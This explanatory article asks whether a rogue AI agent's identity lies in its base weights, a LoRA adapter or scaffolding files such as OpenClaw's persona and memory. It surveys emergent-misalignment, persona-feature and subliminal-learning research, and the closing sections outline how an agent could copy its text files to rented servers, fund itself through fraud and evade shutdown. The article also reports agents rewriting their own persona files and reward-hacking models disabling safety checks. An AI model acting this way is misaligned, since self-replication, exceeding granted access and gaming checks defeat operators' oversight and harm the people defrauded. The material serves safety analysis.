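# Where a rogue AI agent's identity lies: base weights, adapters or scaffolding

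## What is an AI agent made of, and what does it mean to ask where its identity lies?

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages and uses the result of each step to choose the next one. Besides the model, the system includes a program that calls the model repeatedly, written instructions, stored notes, and the passwords and keys that let the system act on other computers. A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that its operators do not effectively control and that pursues goals they did not authorise.

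Stopping a rogue agent permanently requires knowing which components make it the agent it is, since a surviving copy of them may be enough to restart it. "Identity" here has this practical sense and implies nothing about consciousness or moral status.

### From start-up to first action

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, is a convenient example because nearly everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is in readable text files. It is also widely used. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that within weeks of OpenClaw's release, hundreds of thousands of users were connecting it to their email, calendars and file systems.

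Suppose a user asks such an agent to find a free hour tomorrow and book the dentist. The *harness* is the program that calls the model in a loop, runs its tools and loads its files. According to *Agent loop*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation, the harness looks up the conversation that the message belongs to, works out which model to call, and then opens the agent's own folder. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists the files it expects there, including AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, IDENTITY.md for the agent's name, USER.md for facts about the user and MEMORY.md for long-term memory. The harness pastes their contents into the *system prompt*, the block of text that comes before the conversation when the model runs. As Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, the persona text is already there when a turn begins, so the model does not choose whether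 to open SOUL.md. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which documents the OpenClaw files one by one, identifies AGENTS.md, rather than SOUL.md, as the main file governing conduct.

The harness now sends the whole text to the model, which may run on the same machine or in a provider's data centre. The model returns more text. If this includes a tool call, a structured request such as "open tomorrow's calendar", the harness checks the request against the tool's specification, runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a cycle of thought, action and observation that repeats until the task is complete or the agent can get no further. So the harness carries out the agent's first action in the outside world, based on text the model produced.

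None of this alters the model. Each new task starts with an empty context, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so anything that should last has to be stored outside the context. For the agent to remember that its user hates early appointments, the model has to make another tool call to write this to the memory file. The note may not take full effect at once. Hermes Agent, a competing harness, copies its memory files into the system prompt only when a session starts. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* therefore warns users that a new note is saved to disk immediately but doesn't enter the system prompt until the next session. The same delay would apply to a harmful note.

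### The parts, their sizes and who can change them

*Weights* are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. The *base model* is the shared model on which someone builds an agent. It has usually already been trained as an assistant, and the model before that training is the *pretrained model*. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and run. An *adapter* is a small file of extra weights, usually made with a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), that changes a base model's behaviour when the two run together. *Bespoke weights* are a full set of weights that is not publicly available, such as those of a laboratory's closed model or of a model someone has retrained privately.

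*Scaffolding* is everything around the weights that makes a model an agent: the harness, prompts, memory, tools and credentials. It includes the *agent files*, which are the text files that distinguish one agent from another on the same harness (the system prompt, persona file, memory and notes).

| Part | What it stores | Who can change it | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Abilities and trained habits common to every agent that uses it | Its developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware to retrain a copy | Gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes, sometimes more |
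| Adapter | A change in behaviour relative to one particular base model | Anyone who can train on top of that base | Usually megabytes, up to a few gigabytes |
| Bespoke weights | The same kind of content as a base model, in a version few people hold | Whoever holds them | As large as a base model |
| Harness | The loop, the tool code, the loading rules and the permission checks | Its developers and the person who installs it | Megabytes |
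| Agent files | Persona, instructions, memories, plans | The operator and, in many set-ups, the agent itself | Kilobytes at first; memory grows with use |
| Credentials | Access to accounts, servers and rented models | The services that issue them | A line or so of text each |

A model's weights take up far more space than an agent's system prompt. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, fills about 140 gigabytes. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents on Apple desktops, captured OpenClaw's complete system prompt and found a little over 33,000 characters, or roughly one four-millionth of that size. Only part of that prompt is particular to one agent, since about 414 of its 675 lines came from seven workspace files that were templates OpenClaw generates on every fresh installation. Long use adds more text. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026),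 a forensic analysis of OpenClaw, describes readable memory files and a separate database of text fragments that the agent can search by meaning, which an investigator would miss by copying only the readable files.

An agent's parts can be stored in different places. *Autoreflection* (2026) calls each OpenClaw agent "distributed" because the persona file is on the user's disk or virtual machine, while the weights come from a download or a rented service. It also notes that a hidden instruction in something the agent reads can lead it to edit its own persona file. According to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the model in OpenClaw can write the contents of the start-up files and, through an ordinary tool, change which model the session uses.

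The parts of an agent also differ in how easily a human can see and undo changes to them. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five layers: pretraining, later alignment training, self-description, memory, and changes to weights or adapters while the agent is in use. A reviewer can compare two versions of a persona file line by line and restore the old one. The reviewer can also read memory entries, but won't know how strongly they will affect later decisions. A change in weights shows up mainly in behaviour. Tallam's numbers for these differences are illustrative values he chose himself, so the ordering is more useful than the numbers themselves.

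### Why "the same agent" is ambiguous

Thousands of agents can run on one set of weights. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent named Ada that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and whose identity lies wholly in text supplied from outside the model, including a document with eleven explicit values. The developers did not change the model's weights. If the weights were the agent, Ada would be the same agent as someone else's coding assistant running on the same model. The essay *The Pando Problem* makes the point more generally, saying that one model can carry quite different characters through further training or just a different system prompt.

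Conversely, the model can change while the persona and memory stay the same. OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains that when a provider is overloaded, the harness can use the next model on a list for that turn, then return to the original. It can also retry a request on a different model after an OpenAI model refuses it on cybersecurity grounds, unless the user has locked the choice of model. Hermes can also change provider and model mid-session, as Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes. If the weights were the agent, it would disappear whenever a busy server caused a switch and come back when the original model did, but users wouldn't describe it that way.

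*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem of identity from law. It opens with a story in which a Claude agent, trying to improve a home internet connection, makes seventeen copies of itself and enlists models from other companies. One of these AIs uses a defence contractor's network without permission, and nobody can say which one did it or even how many there were. The paper distinguishes two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. *Thin identity* ties an AI's action to a responsible human, much as banks must know whose money they are moving. *Thick identity* picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals.

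Thin identity is useful but limited for dealing with a rogue agent. A court may be able to use it to decide whom to hold liable, but the person who launched the agent may have lost control of it, and knowing that person's name doesn't show which files to delete. Thick identity is harder to establish. Arbel and colleagues observe that an agent's parts can be replaced one by one, like the planks of Theseus's ship, and that a copy may include the weights alone, the weights and the prompt, or the entire conversation as well. They also doubt that an agent has "escaped" merely because its weights have, since its goals may depend on memory, context or a group of subagents that stayed behind. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. Because the company would need to protect its assets, the AIs inside it would have reason to share control only with others that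 have the same goals. This might help to govern agents inside such companies, but it would do little to control one already running outside them.

Zhao and Zhao (2026) give a more definite answer in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*. They accept that the model and harness determine what a system can do at a given moment, but hold that over time the agent consists of its identity record, its memory and its "body" (its versioned code, prompts, tools and policies). The model, underlying harness and server are replaceable. In their account, continuity also requires authority. If someone copies the folder to two servers, both copies hold the same identifier, but only the one with permission to continue may act as the successor. This condition is sensible for a legitimate personal assistant. It is irrelevant for a rogue agent, because nobody authorised the agent in the first place and an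 unauthorised copy that behaves the same way poses the same problem.

### The restart test and the swap test

Two working definitions, neither of them an established term, turn the question into something evidence can settle.

- **Restart test:** which files, added to what anyone can obtain, bring the same behaviour back?
- **Swap test:** replace one part, keep the rest, and see whether the behaviour changes.

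The restart test and the swap test can disagree. Suppose an agent runs on an open-weight model, with a persona file telling it to raise money by deceiving strangers and a memory file full of promising targets. The operator shuts it down and wipes the machine, but a backup of the two text files survives. Anyone can download the same model and harness again, so under the restart test the text files are what matters. If the same files are then run with a different model, whose training makes it refuse to defraud people, the fraud stops, so under the swap test the weights mattered a great deal. Both results are correct, because the restart test identifies which parts are scarce and the weights in this example had a large effect without being scarce.

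Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Its identity record, memory, code version and 22 past task identifiers all came through. This is good evidence that an agent's records can survive a change of model. It does not show that the agent passes the restart test, which concerns behaviour, and Zhao and Zhao say they have not shown that the two versions behave alike. The migration is also not a clean swap test, because the model and harness changed together and a harness can have large effects of its own. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by the software company LangChain in which a better harness around an unchanged model raised task completion from 52.8% to 66.5%, though task completion measures competence, not which ends an agent pursues.

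Swapping one part at a time can also mislead. Tallam rewrote a cautious persona file to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories under the new version, and then restored the original file. The agent's score for decisive style was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new persona and its memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change survived. The new persona without any memories had also scored 7.0. Someone who removed only the memories would have seen no difference in the score and might have concluded that they did nothing, even though they could sustain most of the effect without the new persona file. The experiment used five tasks, one small model and another model as judge, and a decisive style is very different from a rogue aim. But the same mistake is possible wherever two parts can each produce the same behaviour.

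### Three candidate answers

The *reservoir* of a stopped agent is all surviving copies of the parts someone could use to restart it. Which parts belong in the reservoir depends on where the agent's identity lies, and there are three main candidates.

- **Shared base plus adapter.** The agent is a widely available model with a small file of extra weights, so stopping it means finding every copy of that file while the base model remains in general use.
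- **Shared base plus text files.** The agent is a widely available model with a persona, instructions and memories, so stopping it means finding a few pages of text that anyone can copy, paste or rewrite.
- **Bespoke weights.** The agent depends on a full set of weights that the public cannot get, so stopping it may come down to securing a much smaller number of very large files.

Mixed cases are possible. An agent could run on a laboratory's closed model but get its particular aims from a memory file. Deleting the file might then end those aims while leaving a model that still works and could be used with a different memory file.

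## How much of the misbehaviour is already in the base model, and how little must an adapter add?

If a rogue agent consists of a public base model and an adapter, the adapter may hold most of what makes the agent dangerous. It would then be hard to replace, and destroying every copy would do a lot to stop the agent. But the adapter may only bring out behaviour that the base model could already produce. In that case, many different small adapters could produce much the same agent, and anyone with a suitable dataset could train a new one.

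Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that a model can show after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. This research suggests that most of the misbehaviour comes from the base model, although the training data affects what kind appears. The evidence is much weaker on whether an adapter can give an agent a lasting aim.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

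A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies lists of numbers by large weight matrices. For example, a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 weights and turns an input list x of 4,096 numbers into an output list Wx. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a new dataset, and full fine-tuning can adjust every weight in W.

Low-rank adaptation leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices instead. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can compute

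(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax).

The number r is the adapter's *rank*. The adapter adds r × (4,096 + 4,096) weights, which is 8,192 at rank 1 (0.05% of the original 16.8 million) and 262,144 at rank 32 (1.6%).

At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Multiplying the input x by A gives one number, which measures how far x points in one particular direction. The adapter then adds B, scaled by that number, to the matrix's output, so everything it adds is a multiple of the same fixed pattern. This restriction is a better guide to the adapter's limits than its file size is. At two bytes each, its 8,192 weights fill 16 kilobytes, enough for several pages of English text, but the restriction prevents the adapter from using that space freely.

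Most adapters change many matrices at once. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) attached rank-32 adapters to all the main matrices in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of their models, this works out at about 84 million extra weights, or 1% of the model, in a file of roughly 170 megabytes. A rank-1 adapter on the same matrices would take about 5 megabytes.

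### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. Nothing in the examples mentioned the flaws or expressed a wish to harm anyone. When the researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to code, some of the answers were malicious. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% of answers for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1, but only 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In these tests, another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but is still reasonably coherent.

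Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not produce the broad misbehaviour, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The code in the second control was still insecure, which suggests that the misbehaviour came from what insecure code implies about its author when nobody has asked for it.

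Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result and extended it well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote correct and incorrect answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on any of the incorrect sets, but not after training on the correct ones. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

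Wang and colleagues fine-tuned whole models. They also summarise the main early evidence on small adapters, which comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025). Turner's team produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and also with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix. Models with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, but this is a separate finding and should not be read as the rate for the rank-1 adapter.

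Askin and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters to misalign models, each in roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, depending on the size of the model. They trained each adapter on one of twelve datasets of 4,100 examples, which covered every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). In one example, a user who feels better after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping, and the assistant replies that they can simply stop taking the pills. Averaged over all the adapters and all twelve test sets, 52.1% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B were misaligned, and 46.5% from OLMo-3-7B. The training times do not include writing and filtering the examples, but Turner and colleagues have released datasets that would let someone skip that work.

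The misbehaviour in these models spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another, so an adapter trained on bad medical tutoring did more damage to finance tutoring than to medical critique.

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on Betley and colleagues' insecure code at different adapter ranks, then collected 800 answers per version to eight questions unrelated to code. They also fine-tuned all the model's weights on the code and on medical advice.

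| Training data | What training changed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Rank-1 adapter | 10.4% |
| Insecure code | Rank-8 adapter | 7.4% |
| Insecure code | Rank-32 adapter | 5.1% |
| Insecure code | Rank-64 adapter | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | All weights | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | All weights | about 22% |
| Good medical advice | All weights | about 1% |

Among adapters trained on insecure code, the smallest caused the most broad misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to a rank-1 adapter having too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Training instead shifts the model towards a generally malicious persona, which takes less capacity to learn and would write insecure code among other things. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill without the persona.

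This reading is plausible, but it doesn't mean that small adapters are always more dangerous. Models from the same family with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, and training on bad medical advice caused broad misbehaviour even when it could change all the weights. The difference in hardware requirements is more general. The adapter runs needed one GPU, while full fine-tuning of the same model needed eight much more powerful ones.

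### Does the adapter select a character the model already had?

A base model learns from text by and about people, including liars, criminals and fictional villains. If it can already imitate such characters, harmful fine-tuning would only have to make it more likely to imitate one of them.

Wang and colleagues tested this by examining GPT-4o's internal activity with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks that activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained the autoencoder on activity from pretraining text, then used it to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they took 1,000 whose activity had risen and tested each by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activity while it runs.

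The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misbehaviour. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the result with the original GPT-4o is good evidence that the model could already behave this way before anyone trained it on harmful examples.

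Reinforcement learning, which gives the model a score for each answer instead of a written example to copy, can also produce emergent misalignment. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers was enough to cause it, even though a score carries far less information than a written example. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Scores alone seem unlikely to have taught the model a malicious character from scratch.

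Chen and colleagues at Anthropic took a simpler approach in their 2025 work on *persona vectors*. They averaged a model's internal activity when it displayed a trait and when it did not, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a direction for the trait. Drake and Eberstadt explain that adding this direction while the model trains on bad examples can prevent the model from acquiring the trait, because the training no longer has to push the weights that way.

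Drake and Eberstadt used a direction of this sort to study when the misaligned persona first appears. In the pretrained Qwen model, the direction already separated misaligned from aligned responses with a score of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but steering the model with it mostly produced incoherent text. When they moved the direction into a related model that could express it, 2.83% of answers were misaligned, a small increase over the about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing the persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice had a larger effect, cutting misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. So the pretrained model seems to contain the ingredients of the persona, but it may need training as an assistant before it can express them coherently.

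The same pattern appears when researchers intervene during adapter training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction throughout a low-rank training run. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still learned the narrow coding skill.

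Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general account of these findings in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who puts vulnerabilities into code without being asked is probably malicious or incompetent, so training on such examples makes the Assistant more like that sort of person.

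The account explains why the educational control made such a difference, and why *inoculation prompting* works. In inoculation prompting, developers change the training request so that it openly asks for the bad behaviour, and writing insecure code then suggests obedience rather than malice. In Drake and Eberstadt's version of the experiment, inoculation reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and leave open whether a model might have sources of agency outside the Assistant character.

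There are good reasons to doubt that every model contains the same ready-made misaligned persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on six harmful datasets and found clearly different personas. Among Wang and colleagues' models, those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions from four datasets and found little overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the closest pair scored 0.27 and the others between 0.03 and 0.12.

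"Selecting" a character is therefore a slightly misleading description. Harmful training seems to strengthen a mixture of existing traits, and the training data determines the mixture. The adapter does add something, even if it doesn't have to teach the model what malice is.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. Two results suggest this is not the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found just as much emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Drake and Eberstadt found that adapters trained on secure code and on insecure code moved the assistant model back towards its pretrained state by about the same amount, but only those trained on insecure code moved it towards the misaligned persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that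 harmful training may also damage the model's ability to keep different characters distinct, which could happen alongside a change of persona.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found persona features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. Fine-tuning on relevant human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as synthetic questions and answers did. A model may need to see bad behaviour in the assistant's role, or in phrasing typical of a model, to adopt it.

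### What pretraining text about AI contributes

If the characters come from pretraining, changing the pretraining text should change how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

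They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action always offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the main questions, but not those in another set.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions without matching documents |
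|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Their effect carried over to unfamiliar questions and survived later training as an assistant. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

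The bad examples did not have a similarly lasting effect. After the same assistant training, the model pretrained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that represents it more clearly. So more pretraining text about misaligned AI does not necessarily make a base model more dangerous.

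These experiments measured the model's starting tendencies, not how it responded to a harmful adapter. Askin and colleagues came closer to testing the two together. They used a tiny model and an artificial language in which one type of answer stood for misalignment. When they raised the share of "misaligned" examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%, the share of answers in other areas affected by later narrow training on a hard task rose from 7% to 15%. When the task was easy, the pretraining mix made almost no difference. The results support a link between pretraining and how far later training spreads, but because the artificial answers had no harmful meaning, they don't show how strong that link is in a real assistant.

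### From bad answers to a rogue agent

Most of these experiments record one reply to a question and then start again, so they don't show whether an agent would pursue a malicious goal for days. For example, if a plan needed ten harmful steps in a row and the model misbehaved on 40% of steps, each independently of the others, the plan would succeed about once in 10,000 attempts.

Real steps would not be independent, because the harness adds each one to the transcript, so one malicious action could make the next more likely. An adapter also affects every call to the model, including the first call of a new session, when there is no transcript to influence the model. These are reasons to think an adapter could support a persistent aim, but they are not evidence that it does.

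Wang and colleagues partly answer this. They trained models to cheat on coding tasks by tampering with the tests that checked their work. The cheating models scored 0% for misalignment on the main questions, but they were more likely to disable safety checks when this helped with a task, and to answer confidently when the question required tools they didn't have. This behaviour is closer to what a rogue agent would do than a rude or reckless answer is, and the standard questions didn't detect it. These are still isolated choices, with no sign of a single aim behind them.

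The rates also vary widely. Part of the variation comes from measurement. Drake and Eberstadt count incoherent answers in the total, which lowers their percentages, whereas Askin and colleagues use prompts formatted like the training data, which produce bad behaviour more often. But much of the variation is real. Wang and colleagues had to make 75% of the coding examples insecure before even mild misalignment appeared, while 25% bad examples were enough for health advice. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a developer worried about accidental misalignment. It is less of an obstacle to someone who wants a misaligned adapter and can try several datasets and keep whichever works best.

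Harmful training sometimes produces only narrow misbehaviour, as it did when Drake and Eberstadt trained all of Qwen2.5-32B's weights on insecure code. Later work by Soligo and colleagues, which Askin and colleagues summarise, found that training moves a model more easily into general misalignment than into misbehaviour confined to one subject. Narrow misbehaviour is not necessarily safer, because a rogue agent could do great harm with one kind of misbehaviour.

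Further training can also reverse the effect, often with very little data. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any of their twelve subject and task combinations brought misalignment close to zero. These results fit the idea that the original assistant persona is still present and easy to bring back. But retraining helps only with a copy of the model that someone can retrain. It doesn't change the harmful adapter file, and anyone who has that file can load it again.

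If every copy of that file disappeared, someone with the same dataset could train another adapter in about an hour. The new adapter would probably cause similar misbehaviour, though it would not be an exact replacement. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their insecure-code training with different random starting points, the resulting persona directions had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.84. In their transplant experiment, one run out of four produced too few misaligned answers to measure a direction. Under the restart test, a public base model and a public dataset can bring back the same kind of misbehaviour, but nobody has shown that they can bring back a particular agent with a particular aim.

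### Why an adapter depends on its base model

An adapter is a list of changes to specific weights, so it normally works only with the model it was trained on. Most obviously, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix cannot attach to a matrix with different dimensions.

Even models with matching dimensions probably have different internal directions. If you reordered the units inside one layer of a model and rearranged the connecting weights to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, but an adapter trained on the original order would read from and write to the wrong units. Two models trained separately from the start differ in far more complicated ways, so a pattern that pushes one towards malice could be noise in the other.

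Drake and Eberstadt's transplant worked between two models descended from the same pretrained model, so at least some of their internal directions had kept the same meaning. The transplant moved a single direction, not a whole adapter, and its effect was small. It is reasonable to expect an adapter to work partially on a close relative of its base model, but the strength of the effect would need testing in each case.

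Someone who has both parts can also combine them permanently by calculating W + BA and saving the result. Askin and colleagues did this before retraining their misaligned models. The merged model needs no separate adapter file, but it is as large as the original base model.

### What subliminal learning adds

A trait can pass between models with the same base through training data as well as through a copied adapter. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*, in which a "teacher" model with some trait generates data and a "student" model picks up the trait by training on it. In their best-known example, the teacher preferred owls and generated only sequences of numbers, yet the student came to prefer owls too. As *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) explains, this worked as long as the two models shared a base model.

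This probably happens because the teacher differs from the student by only a small change in weights. When the student learns to match the teacher's outputs, even on an unrelated subject, training tends to move its weights in the direction the teacher's moved, so the student acquires the trait too.

Misalignment can also be passed on this way. Askin and colleagues trained misaligned teacher models, collected their replies to harmless prompts and removed any that another model judged unsafe or incoherent. Student models trained on the remaining replies still became misaligned. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average misalignment rate was 52.1% for the teachers and 29.8% for the students. The students' rate rose to about 40% when they learned from the teachers' full probabilities for each next word instead of just the finished text. Students picked up much less misalignment from replies to mathematics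 problems than from replies to general requests.

Several experiments support the condition that the teacher and student models must share a base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between OLMo and Qwen models. In four of the six tests the student's preference fell below its starting level, and the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) passed the skill of counting letters from one copy of a Qwen model to another. In the more successful version of the experiment, the student reached 59.8% accuracy, against 26.6% for a student that had learned from an ordinary copy in the original set-up. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control at 9.3%.

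*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, found that subliminal learning did not strictly require the teacher and student to have the same starting weights, pretraining text, size or architecture. The experiments used pretrained models that had not been trained as assistants, which may explain some of the disagreement. A shared base clearly makes transfer more likely, but it would be unwise to treat a different base as complete protection.

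Through subliminal learning, the text a rogue agent produces could carry part of its behaviour into another model, even after the agent's adapter is gone. This would happen only if someone trained a model on enough of that text, and the result would probably be a weaker version of the original. The trait can also start outside an adapter. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes work in which the teacher's trait came from its system prompt and the student learned a matching internal direction during fine-tuning, so a persona that starts as a few lines of text can end up in another model's weights.

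## Can a persona file and a memory file make a rogue agent on their own?

Changing an agent's persona file takes no training data and no GPU, and the change takes effect the next time the harness loads the file. If a few pages of text can give an agent a harmful aim and keep it working towards that aim, anyone with a copy of those pages could restart the agent on a rented model.

Strictly speaking, they can't, because text can't act without a harness and a capable model. But almost anyone can download or rent both. There is some evidence that quite ordinary text can make an agent hostile, and better evidence that saved text can make a change in behaviour last. It is much less clear whether text could sustain an agent that has to survive without its operator.

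### What OpenClaw's files do

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, divide the files of agents like OpenClaw into three groups. Instruction files, such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, describe how the agent should act. Memory files, such as session logs and notes sorted by topic, hold what the agent has learned. Configuration files hold settings, such as which service to call and which credentials to use, and include HEARTBEAT.md, a list of recurring tasks.

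HEARTBEAT.md lets the agent act when nobody has sent it a message. OpenClaw runs scheduled checks every 30 minutes by default, according to the blogger thezvi in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*. That gives the agent 48 chances a day to act on text that someone, possibly the agent itself, wrote earlier. According to a warning thezvi quotes, the agent has full command-line access to the machine, a browser logged in to the user's accounts, and access to email and calendars.

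The agent must be able to rewrite most of these files to do its job. Chen and colleagues contrast this with cloud-hosted assistants, which also store data such as chat history but update it through a separate interface. When an agent runs on the user's own machine, its persona and memory are ordinary files, which it changes with the same commands and permissions it uses for any other document. An agent that can edit documents can therefore edit its own persona, and if it can also upload them, it can upload everything that distinguishes it from other agents.

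### Copying an agent without its weights

A closed model can run outside its laboratory only if someone or something gets its weights out, and these are a very large and closely guarded file. An OpenClaw-like agent could spread without taking the weights, by copying only its text. One name for an agent that spreads this way is a *personality self-replicator*.

The argument that such agents are feasible starts with how small their files are. The text that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is about 50 kilobytes. Its history and to-do lists might bring that to a megabyte, still a millionth of the terabyte that a model with 500 billion weights takes up. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would upload the megabyte in under a second and the terabyte in just over nine days.

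The agent doesn't need to copy the harness or a model to a new server. The server can download the harness from the public repository or from one of tens of thousands of copies, and the harness can send its text to a model that a company rents out. To use that model, the server needs only an access key and a way to pay.

Suppose the agent that booked a dentist's appointment also has the password to its user's cloud hosting account. It could rent a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start the harness. The two agents would then have the same persona and notes, and no weights would have moved. This is fine if the user asked for a second copy. Users can reasonably want to move an agent, and OpenClaw's October 2026 release notes, *v2026.10.1*, list full backups as a feature. Copying becomes dangerous when the user isn't paying attention, or when the copy runs where the user can't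 shut it down.

Paying for the server and the model is probably the hardest part to keep up. Some hosting is free, and an agent may have access to its user's credit card, but in the long run it would need an income. Possible sources include gig work, donations, selling cryptocurrency tokens and fraud. By early 2026 people had tried several ways of making agents pay for themselves, and many failed but a few worked.

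If copies did start to spread, they would diverge, because agents edit their own files. Some copies would end up with text that made further copying more likely, and those copies would become more common without anyone planning it. An agent could also take in part of another agent's persona or notes, so lineages would have no clear boundaries between them.

On this argument, the danger is smaller than that from copied weights. The most likely harms are those people already cause, such as phishing, spam, cryptocurrency scams and the theft of computing power, but on a larger scale and at lower cost. The damage would be more like that from computer viruses, which is expensive but does not threaten civilisation. A model that could steal its own weights and run them elsewhere would probably be capable enough to make a takeover a realistic danger. Copying text takes much less skill, so the smaller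 problem would probably come first.

The technical steps in this argument are easy. RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers both this route and copying weights. It's less certain that an agent would take these steps unprompted, keep paying its bills for months, or behave the same way on a different model. A personality self-replicator would also depend on outside companies, any of which could cut it off. It could reduce that dependence by switching providers or using an open-weight model, though an open-weight model would need suitable hardware.

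Some personas already spread by much simpler means. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes chatbot personas that spread through their users. Someone who has become attached to a persona posts text that brings it out, and other people try that text in their own chatbots. Every new copy needs another willing person, so the spread stops if people lose interest. A personality self-replicator could also persuade or pay people to help it, but it would not need a person for each copy.

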